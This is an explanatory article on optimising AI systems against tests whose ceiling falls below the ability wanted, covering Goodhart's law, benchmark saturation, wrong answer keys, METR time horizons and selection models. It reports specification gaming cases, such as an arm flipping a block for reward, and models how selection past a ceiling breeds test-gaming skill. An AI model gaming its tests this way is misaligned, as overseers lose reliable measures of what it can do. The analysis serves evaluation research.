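# Optimising AI systems against a test when the wanted ability exceeds what the testers can measure

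## What is wanted, what is measured and what is selected

Optimising an AI system against a test means changing the system, or choosing among versions of it, to raise its score on the test. Most of machine learning works this way. Developers want a system to have some ability, such as writing correct programs or playing good chess. They can rarely write that ability down as a formula, so they instead try to raise a number that tends to rise and fall with it. This works very well while the number tracks the ability. Problems arise when a system gets so good that the people, programs or exams that produce the number can no longer distinguish a better system from a good one. Developers can keep optimising after that, but it is far from clear what they will get.

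### The parts of the process

The trait is the ability the designers want more of, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the score that stands in for the trait during selection or training. The tester is whoever or whatever assigns the score, such as a teacher with a marking scheme, a suite of automatic tests or another model. The process also needs a source of different candidates to score, and a rule that keeps the high scorers and drops the rest. Selection pressure is how strongly the rule favours high scorers. A rule that keeps the top 10% of candidates applies more pressure than one that keeps the top half.

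*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple mathematical model of this. Each possible state *s* of a system has a true value *G(s)*, which the person in charge cares about but knows too little to act on directly, and a measured value *M(s)*. The person picks a threshold *c* and allows only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. The rule does not depend on *G*, so a higher threshold raises *G* only to the extent that states with a high *M* also have a high *G*.

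Horse breeding has all of these parts. A breeder who wants speed times the horses and mates the fastest, and the shuffling of genes in each foal supplies the variation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses horse breeding to explain evolutionary search. In evolutionary search, a program copies a data structure that serves as a genome, changes parts of it at random, and scores the results with a fitness function, a rule people write to rank the candidates. A researcher who wants a legged robot to walk steadily might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, and breed from those that got furthest. Distance is then a proxy for steady walking, the trait the researcher wants. The researcher hopes that the controllers that go furthest also walk steadily, but in a similar case some artificial creatures evolved to fall over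 instead of walking.

Lehman and colleagues also describe digital evolution without a fitness function. Programs vary and compete for processor time or storage space, and those that last long enough to copy themselves leave descendants. This selection has no target, so there is no designer's score that could differ from what the designer wants.

Choosing the best of several models is also a form of selection. A company that trains five versions of a model on slightly different data and releases the one with the best exam results has selected on a proxy. The effect is small if the company does this only once, but the effects start to add up if it builds the next five versions from the winner.

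Gradient descent, the method by which developers train language models, is the least obvious case. There is one model instead of a population, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. At each step the training program works out, for each number, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the score, and how steeply. It then moves all of them slightly in the better direction. Evolution only compares the scores of finished candidates and keeps the higher ones, with no indication of which change helped or what to change next. Because gradient descent follows the slope of the score, it can improve a huge number of these numbers at once, where random changes would mostly do damage. However, a won game or a passed exam does not have a slope, so in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) the program has to estimate the slope of the average score from many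 attempts. Neither evolution nor gradient descent has any access to the trait except through the score.

### Beating the testers and escaping their measurement

The trouble begins when testers can no longer score a system's performance. A system can become better than its testers before this happens, because testers can often score a performance that they could not come close to giving. For example, a high-jump judge who could never clear two metres can still see whether the bar stayed up.

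Chess shows both situations. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI, a program of the time, plays decently and wins some tournaments but is much weaker than a grandmaster. Grandmasters could grade a program's moves, or testers could check whether it finds the best move in a set position and avoids blunders. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades and produced rankings that basically matched the programs' real strength. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. Ten years later every serious engine was stronger than the best humans, and the grades would have been useless as a measure of strength.

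This is a thought experiment, since nobody measured chess engines that way for long enough to see the method fail. A grandmaster who grades a move compares it with what he or she can work out about the position. If the point of the move lies deeper than that, it looks like a mistake and the engine loses marks. A stronger engine can therefore score below a weaker one, rather than just level with it.

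Suppose instead that the engine plays against grandmasters. Nobody has to understand the moves, because the rules decide who won. This is a far better test, but it too has a limit. As Manheim points out, a grandmaster who keeps losing cannot necessarily tell whether an engine is slightly stronger or much stronger, and two engines that win every game against humans have the same score. The chess world ranks engines by having them play each other, so the opposition improves along with the engines and they can still lose. According to Manheim, this is how people know that programs did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

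So testers of the same trait, playing strength, can stop being useful at very different levels. The test ceiling is the level of the trait above which a higher level no longer reliably raises the score. The ceiling is a property of the test, and the trait may extend well beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a wind gauge that may read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Below that limit, the reading is a fair guide to how much damage the wind will do. At or above it, two storms with the same reading may do very different damage. Tests of AI systems have ceilings for several reasons, including errors in the answer key.

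Mathematics resembles the chess match. People can check a rigorous proof that they could not have found, so Manheim expects that they will probably notice when a system becomes superhuman at proving things. Superhuman ability is harder to recognise in medicine. Suppose a model detects cancer on scans where no human can see any. If the test takes its correct answers from human experts, each such detection counts as an error, and the better model gets the lower score. Some of those patients will later develop a cancer that doctors can diagnose, but somebody would have to go back and correct the score, and Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone will. If a system instead recommends a drug that the textbooks advise against, the doctor won't prescribe it, so no later outcome can show that the system was right.

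Manheim perhaps distinguishes these fields a little too sharply. A randomised trial measures treatments by what happens to the patients, much as a game measures moves by who wins, so a trial of the system's odd recommendations would be informative. But someone must first agree to give patients a treatment that their doctors believe is wrong. Whether testers can measure superhuman performance therefore depends less on the subject than on whether they can observe the results, how long they must wait and what they must risk.

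### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

The best-known statement about optimising a measure comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on the UK's experience at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published it in 1976 and lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was discussing the fashion for steering an economy by money supply targets, and he describes the sentence as a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

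The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote is later and broader than the original. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* credits the now familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on auditing British universities. Goodhart had in mind a relationship between two quantities, which breaks down when people put pressure on it. The popular version leaves out the relationship and mentions only the measure. Neither wording covers how much pressure it takes, or what happens to the thing people wanted the measure for.

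Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is closely related and arguably older. It holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, an achievement test may have been a good guide to schooling until contractors' pay depended on pupils' gains in it. The contractors then taught pupils the answers to particular questions on the final test.

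Teachers and bankers change their behaviour because they know about the measure. A population of robot controllers has no such knowledge, but Manheim and Garrabrant argue that these laws still apply to machines. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy that optimisation causes, and they distinguish several mechanisms behind it. Some require an agent with its own aims, as in Texarkana, while others require only a noisy or simplified measure and a rule that keeps whatever scores highest on it.

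The most visible form of the problem in AI is raising the score by a route that the designers did not intend. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2020) draws on a collection of around 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

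That failure did not involve a test ceiling like the grandmasters', because anyone watching the arm could see that it had not stacked the blocks. The designers had left something out of the formula, and they could add it once they saw the result. For strong systems, the most important cases are those where looking at the result does not settle whether the system did what was wanted. In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the upturned block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. In Go, the final position showed which kind Move 37 was. They also note that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a small error in the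 score can do more harm as systems improve.

### When the score stops registering the trait

Suppose the planners of 1970 had also used the grandmasters' grades to breed chess engines. In each generation they keep the top 10% by grade, copy them with small random changes, and send the new games back for grading. At first, grades and playing strength rise together. Eventually the engines play so well that the grandmasters can no longer recognise a better move, but the planners see only the grades and keep selecting by them.

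Playing strength could keep growing, if whatever earns good grades (looking further ahead, say) also wins games. Manheim suggests something like this when he writes that developers can keep improving new generations of models with current techniques after they have lost the means to measure them, though he asserts it more than he argues it. Strength could also stall, because a variant that plays better but earns no better grade is copied no more than its rivals, so selection doesn't spread its improvement. Or strength could decline as selection favours something else, such as playing moves that impress grandmasters, and the latest engines would then earn excellent grades but lose to earlier ones. Researchers use "overoptimisation" to mean continuing past the point where the trait stops improving or gets worse.

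Goodhart's law is compatible with either of these outcomes, since a measure can become unreliable while the trait is still improving or because the trait has collapsed. With chess engines, the planners could find out which had happened in an afternoon by having the newest generation play the older ones. Those games would be a held-out test, meaning one whose results play no part in the selection. A hospital that has trained its system on doctors' opinions has no comparable test. Most experimental evidence on the question therefore has to come from cases more like chess, where one measure drives the selection and a better one is available for checking what happened to the trait.

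## How a test stops telling strong systems apart

A test can stop telling strong systems apart for several reasons, some much easier to fix than others. The questions may be too easy, or some of the official answers may be wrong. The markers may be unable to follow a good answer. There may also be so few hard questions that luck decides which system does best on them. Some of these problems only bunch the scores of strong systems together, but others give the better system a lower score, which is worse for anyone who selects systems by score.

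### Questions that are too easy

An easy exam cannot separate the best pupils, and item response theory puts numbers on this. It is a set of statistical methods that estimate, from a table of right and wrong answers, how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In its common logistic form, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

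Here *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and *a* sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises around that difficulty. When ability θ equals *b*, the chance is one half. With *a* = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Testers learn most from a question when the test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. If success is almost certain, a right answer tells them little they didn't already know. The information in one question is a²P(1−P), where P is the chance of a right answer and a sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. This equals the square of the slope of P with respect to ability, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. It peaks at P = 0.5 and falls towards zero as P approaches 1. The information in separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly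 one divided by the square root of the total.

Take a test of 100 questions, all with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2:

| Ability θ | Expected score out of 100 | Total information | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 95.3 | 4.5 | about 0.47 |
| 8 | 99.75 | 0.25 | about 2.0 |

When a system's ability rises from 2 to 3, it gets about 23 more answers right, far more than the chance variation of about 5. A rise from 8 to 9 adds only about 0.16 of a right answer on average. A system at 8 already gets full marks on about 78% of attempts, and a perfect score gives no upper bound on its ability.

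The differences the test no longer detects may still matter, especially to anyone who plans to run the system thousands of times a day. On these questions, a system at 5 makes a mistake about once in 21 attempts, and a system at 8 about once in 400. Getting the standard error at θ = 8 back down to 0.2 would take about 10,000 questions of the same kind, or 100 questions of difficulty 8, if somebody could write them.

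The difficulty scale also depends on who has taken the test. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that AI researchers usually derive it from a population of models, which changes quickly. They propose defining a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 version of their scale, one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question. This scale would stay fixed while models improve, but it could not measure difficulty beyond about level 10, because there are only about 8 billion people.

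Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the highest level observed and their scores are too similar to tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error. They converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. They class an index of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

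That count depends heavily on how question numbers enter the formula. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For a 400-question benchmark on which the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 91%, their index is about 0.78, or high saturation. Counting all 400 questions lowers it to about 0.007, or very low saturation. When they recalculated the index using every question, they found that the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. So the ranking is fairly trustworthy, but the claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" is much less so. They also find that larger benchmarks are less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this, since a larger *n* reduces the noise.

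Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four private ones. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated than newer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A saturated benchmark may still be a good one because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, the models may have mastered the task. If people only want a system that can add, they do not need a test that ranks perfect adders. The ceiling matters when the ability they want extends beyond what the questions can measure.

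### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A system that gives whatever answer the key's writer would have given scores 100%. A company that keeps the higher scorer therefore discards the more accurate system.

This only happens near the top of the scale. If systems make many mistakes of their own, and those mistakes rarely match the errors in the key, then a system that is right 60% of the time scores about 57% and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 76%. The errors in the key lower both scores but leave the systems in the right order. As systems improve, however, these errors account for a larger share of the marks they lose. For the system that is right 80% of the time, the share is about a sixth. For one that is right 99% of the time, more than four-fifths of the questions it "failed"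 are ones where the key is wrong.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check models' solutions to 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that at least 59.4% of these tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every task correctly could score as low as about 84%.

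The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's conclusion that scores increasingly reflected this exposure instead of general coding ability. The two faults make each other worse. A programming task usually has many correct solutions, but a faulty test might accept only those that use a function name not given in the task. A model that has seen the original solution can reproduce the name, while a better programmer who hasn't seen it has to guess. Such a model is very close to the system that copies the key's author, even though nobody designed it to cheat.

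Tests written by experts also contain errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, the hardest of which are at research level. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of these errors may not have made the official answer wrong, but the figure is high for a benchmark that people used to judge whether models could do advanced mathematics. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data.

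Testers can fix an error in the answer key once they find it, but they usually look for errors where models fail, as OpenAI did. This finds questions where a correct answer is marked wrong, but tends to miss questions where models make the same mistake as the key, because those answers are marked correct.

### Answers the judge cannot follow

Much of the useful work an AI system can do, such as writing a research plan or a long informal proof, has no answer key, so someone has to read the result and judge how good it is. They may mark down work that is too deep for them to follow, as grandmasters may when they grade chess moves.

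The score then depends both on how often the system is right and on how often the judge recognises that it is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge rejects all bad answers but also misses some good ones. A system that gives good answers 80% of the time, and has 95% of them accepted, scores 76%. A stronger system gives good answers 90% of the time, but more of them are unfamiliar, so the judge accepts only 80% of its good answers and it scores 72%. Testers can't fix this by correcting a fixed list of bad questions, as they could with a wrong answer key. The fault gets worse as systems improve, and the judge can't discover it without help.

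Giving the marking to a model does not yet work for everything. When METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models may be more useful as judges if they compare how systems reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on questions that had become too easy. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and selected questions that the three strongest models in one group had all answered correctly. A language model then compared pairs of correct solutions to those questions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how models released in the next half-year would do on harder questions.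 Their error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average model of the previous half-year. That is a weak baseline, since newer models are usually better. But scores alone could not have separated the models on the easy questions, because every solution compared was correct.

The method was less dependable when the researchers tried it on earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the same low bar in four out of ten cases. In particular, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers had calibrated it on models from late 2024, most of which did not work that way, and a method calibrated on weaker models might be expected to underestimate stronger ones. The method also needs the models' reasoning, which companies often do not publish. When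 the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the error roughly tripled in coding, science and cybersecurity.

### Too few hard tasks

A test can have correct answers and some very hard tasks and still fail to measure a strong system because it has too few tasks near that system's level. The best-known case is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

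Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that this is a form of item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR estimates α and β separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero. To estimate it well, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't.

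By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

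In March METR tested an early version of Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. The two horizons alone therefore do not show that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, although a task-by-task comparison might. When METR added the result to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

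Most of the suite's 228 tasks were far too short to help measure Mythos Preview, just as the easy questions in the worked example give almost no information about a system at θ = 8. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. The problem had already appeared with weaker models. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range it considered relevant, and pointed out that one or two more successes there would raise the estimate significantly. A developer could get those successes by training on similar tasks.

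Repeating the same tasks does not make up for a lack of tasks. METR reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. If a model always solves a task, METR learns little more from six attempts than from one.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite and recalculated the horizons of models it had already tested. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

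Broken tasks distort results most when testers care about high reliability. METR does not report a 99% time horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could skew it. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible to pass, no system that did the work as intended could pass 99% of them.

Even with more tasks, the time horizon would be an uneven measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's data and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human times were also missing or invalid for 29% of the tasks, so METR used an expert's value for those. Even an exact figure for a horizon of several days would therefore need careful interpretation.

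METR publishes its intervals and says when they are too wide, while most benchmark papers do neither. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that a review of 445 benchmark papers found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, some of the tasks take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Even so, METR's post on the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

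### Whether people will run out of hard tests

Harder tasks and better answer keys would raise most of these ceilings, at least for a while. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, think that people will eventually be unable to supply them. In what they call the "post-comprehension regime", current benchmarking methods cannot measure any significant improvement in leading models. They argue that at least one of four tasks is then beyond people: reliably writing questions at the frontier, verifying the reference answers, judging whole answers, or telling a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

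Their argument about writing questions starts from the recent history of mathematics benchmarks. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, as soon as they came out. Research mathematicians spent months producing the few hundred problems in FrontierMath, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro still solved only 31.3% of its hardest tier. But by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of that tier, and Epoch AI declared it saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

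People are still writing tests that the best models fail. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of them, while the best leading model at the time scored 0.5%. METR's new suite is another example. Marro and colleagues write as though people can no longer produce hard, verified questions, which is premature. In their appendix, they claim only that this loss is likely.

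The experiment by Marro and colleagues does not settle the question either. It used mathematics questions written by models, such as finding the singular points and genus of a given curve. The human adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates and could use any tool they liked. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot study superhuman evaluation directly.

The new benchmarks only partly solve these problems. ARC-AGI-3 is hard for models because it tests something that people do well and models did badly. There may be many more such gaps to find, but tests of this kind cannot rank systems that have closed them all. These tests also lose their difficulty quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, under the foundation's standard conditions, six months after the benchmark's release.

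Cost may limit testers sooner than comprehension does. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so just measuring the length of a task that takes a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, would require about 640 hours of skilled labour. A suite would need dozens of such tasks, and the models might have improved by the time it was ready.

The argument about verifying answers is weaker in fields where a program can check them. Proof assistants, for example, check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a model's formal proof is too long for people to read, they have to trust the proof assistant, which is much smaller and more stable than the model, and read the statement it checked. Marro and colleagues' objection that people must trust the model therefore does not hold. They object more convincingly that the formal statement may not match what its author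 meant, and that many important tasks have no formal version.

Some questions can be made harder with no obvious limit, even though the question writer knows the answers in advance. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them. Marro and colleagues concede that automatic generation works where the task has a formal specification. But skill at factoring may have little to do with the trait the designers want, such as good judgement in research. Tests whose questions are easier to generate and check may be more likely to measure something narrower than that trait.

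Testers don't have to guess how difficult a question is if some systems get it right and others fail, because item response theory can infer the difficulty from the results. It can't explain why every system fails a question. The question may be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong. For SWE-bench Verified, people had to read the tasks to find out which. They will struggle to tell when a question is too hard for them as well.

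Marro and colleagues propose a remedy in which models write the tests. This may work better for mathematics questions than for other kinds of test. For its November results, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

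## What selection does after the test reaches its ceiling

When a test can no longer tell strong candidates apart, designers can still use it to keep some and drop others. The population may change as quickly as before, but in different traits. Geneticists worked out how to calculate such changes in plants and animals, and the same calculation applies to any process that copies some candidates more than others.

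### Two equations for selection

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. If offspring resemble their parents, the change is

ΔT̄ = Cov(w, T) / w̄

Here *T* is the trait, *w* is the number of offspring a candidate leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. A candidate's relative fitness is *w*/*w̄*, so the change in the average trait equals the trait's covariance with relative fitness. If copying alters the trait, the full equation has a second term, E(w ΔT)/w̄, which is the average change between parent and offspring, with each parent counted once per offspring.

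Suppose four programs have abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. The designers make three copies of the best program and one of the second best, so the next generation has abilities 4, 4, 4 and 3. The average rises by 1.25, which equals the covariance between a program's ability and its number of copies. If the test is so easy that the best three programs all get full marks, those three are equally likely to be copied, and the expected gain falls to 0.5. If all four get full marks, the designers are choosing at random and the expected gain is zero.

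Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, *S*, is the chosen parents' average minus the whole population's average. Heritability, *h*², is the fraction of this advantage that the offspring inherit, and the resulting gain, *R*, is the product of the two. If a herd of horses averages 60 km/h, the chosen parents average 64 km/h and heritability is 0.35, the foals should average about 61.4 km/h. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like good feeding. *S* equals the covariance in the Price equation, so the breeder's equation only adds a correction for imperfect inheritance. An exact copy of a program inherits everything, so its heritability is 1.

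### A population that passes the ceiling

Suppose every candidate has a level of the trait, *T*, and a level of gaming skill, *G*. Gaming skill covers anything else that raises the score, such as guessing what format the marker prefers. Across the candidates, *T* and *G* are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The test has a ceiling at *c*:

score = min(T, c) + 0.5G

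In each round, the designers keep the top 10% by score and copy them. The copies inherit both qualities in full, and small random changes then restore the spread of each quality to 1 without moving the averages.

In a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. While the whole population is far below the ceiling, the score is *T* + 0.5*G*. Its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.12, and the kept candidates score about 1.96 points above average. The trait accounts for 80% of the variance and so for 80% of this advantage, or 1.57 points. Gaming accounts for the other 0.39 points, and since each unit of *G* adds half a point, *G* has risen by 0.78.

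When every candidate is far above the ceiling, they all get the same *c* points for the trait, so the top 10% by score are the top 10% by gaming skill.

| Position of the population | Gain in T per round | Gain in G per round |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the ceiling | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Average exactly at the ceiling | about 0.63 | about 1.56 |
| Far above the ceiling | 0 | 1.75 |

So selection for gaming skill more than doubles in strength once the trait stops affecting scores. Gaming skill raised scores from the start, but before the ceiling, places in the top 10% also depended on the trait.

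The designers would find this hard to see from the scores. The average score rises by 1.96 points a round below the ceiling and by 0.88 points above it, so progress seems to have slowed by about half, although progress in the trait has stopped. Stricter selection doesn't help. If the designers keep only the top 1%, the gains far above the ceiling are 0 in *T* and 2.67 in *G*.

Real ceilings are rarely this sharp. In the logistic model of item response theory, the effect of ability on the score fades gradually, so selection on the trait weakens over many rounds instead of stopping at one point. Gradient descent has the same problem as selection. Above the ceiling, a small change that affects only *T* doesn't alter the score, so training doesn't favour it. The slope for *G* is still as steep as before.

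### Whether the trait stalls, decays or keeps growing

In this example *T* stalls above the ceiling, but only because *T* and *G* are independent and the random changes do no harm on average. Let *r* be the correlation between *T* and *G* across candidates, and *d* the average effect of the random changes on *T*. Far above the ceiling, the change in the trait per round is then

ΔT̄ = 1.75r + d

The trait stalls if this sum is zero and decays if it is negative. The sum can be negative in two ways. One is that copying does damage, since most random changes to a working program make it worse. With *d* = −0.1, the trait still gains 1.47 per round below the ceiling, and the designers would hardly notice the difference. Above the ceiling, the trait falls by 0.1 per round because selection no longer removes the damaged candidates.

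The trait can also decay because it competes with gaming skill. A small model that uses part of its capacity to imitate the marker's favourite style has less left for solving the problem. If *r* is −0.3, the trait falls by about 0.53 per round even when copying does no damage.

The trait keeps growing if *r* is positive and large enough to outweigh the damage. With *r* = 0.3 and no damage, it gains 0.53 per round, about a third of its former rate. Even a correlation of 0.06 would offset a *d* of −0.1. Such a correlation is probably the best argument for Manheim's expectation that systems will keep improving after people can no longer measure them, but it has to last. Chess engines might first earn better grades by planning better, which also wins games, and later by playing in a style that grandmasters admire, which may not. Designers can therefore infer little about *r* a hundred rounds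 later from a correlation they measured in early generations.

### Luck and the optimiser's curse

Scores also include luck. Unlike gaming skill, luck does not pass to offspring. If luck of the same size replaces 0.5*G* in the example, the kept candidates below the ceiling again score 1.96 points above average, but their offspring score only 1.57 points above it when the designers test them. The missing 0.39 points were luck, and this drop is called regression to the mean. Far above the ceiling, luck alone decides which candidates are kept, so selection changes the population only by chance. Luck therefore makes selection less effective but does not build up over the rounds, whereas any fault in the test that candidates can exploit and pass on does build up.

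*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people pick the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to win if its error is positive. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options, the average rises to about 2, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

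The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) found a mistake in their simulation and corrected their original figures for three options with equally spaced true values. The spacing and the overestimate below are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Spacing between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
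| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |

The 2006 paper had given the overestimate for the middle case, a spacing of 1, as only 0.22. Designers move down this table as a test nears its ceiling. The systems may still differ greatly in the trait, but the differences in their expected scores shrink towards zero while the luck remains. The designers then choose the best system less often and overestimate the winner's score by more.

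The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the highest scorer may still be the right choice even when its score is too optimistic. This holds only if all the scores are about equally reliable. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of how many it contains. One estimate is 50 and has almost no error. The other nine boxes contain 45 coins each, but their estimates have large errors and range from 36 to 60. Picking the box marked 60 therefore yields fewer coins than picking the box marked 50. A company may make the same mistake if it compares one model's score on a dozen hard tasks with another's score on a thousand.

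Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand. If trait and error are both normal and independent, the best guess is

average T + [Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error))] × (score − average score)

In the example below the ceiling, the fraction in square brackets is 0.8, so a candidate that scores 2 points above average probably has a trait about 1.6 above average. This adjustment can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Mudd (2025) tested a method of this general kind in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. The method performed well in simulations, even ones that violated some of its assumptions, and gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives in a separate empirical evaluation.

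Several readers of the forum post asked where the prior knowledge is supposed to come from. To adjust scores near a test's ceiling, testers have to know how much the trait varies among systems that all get nearly full marks, which the test doesn't measure. Far above the ceiling, the adjustment can only give every system the same estimate, which is justified by the evidence but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

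### Four forms of Goodhart's law

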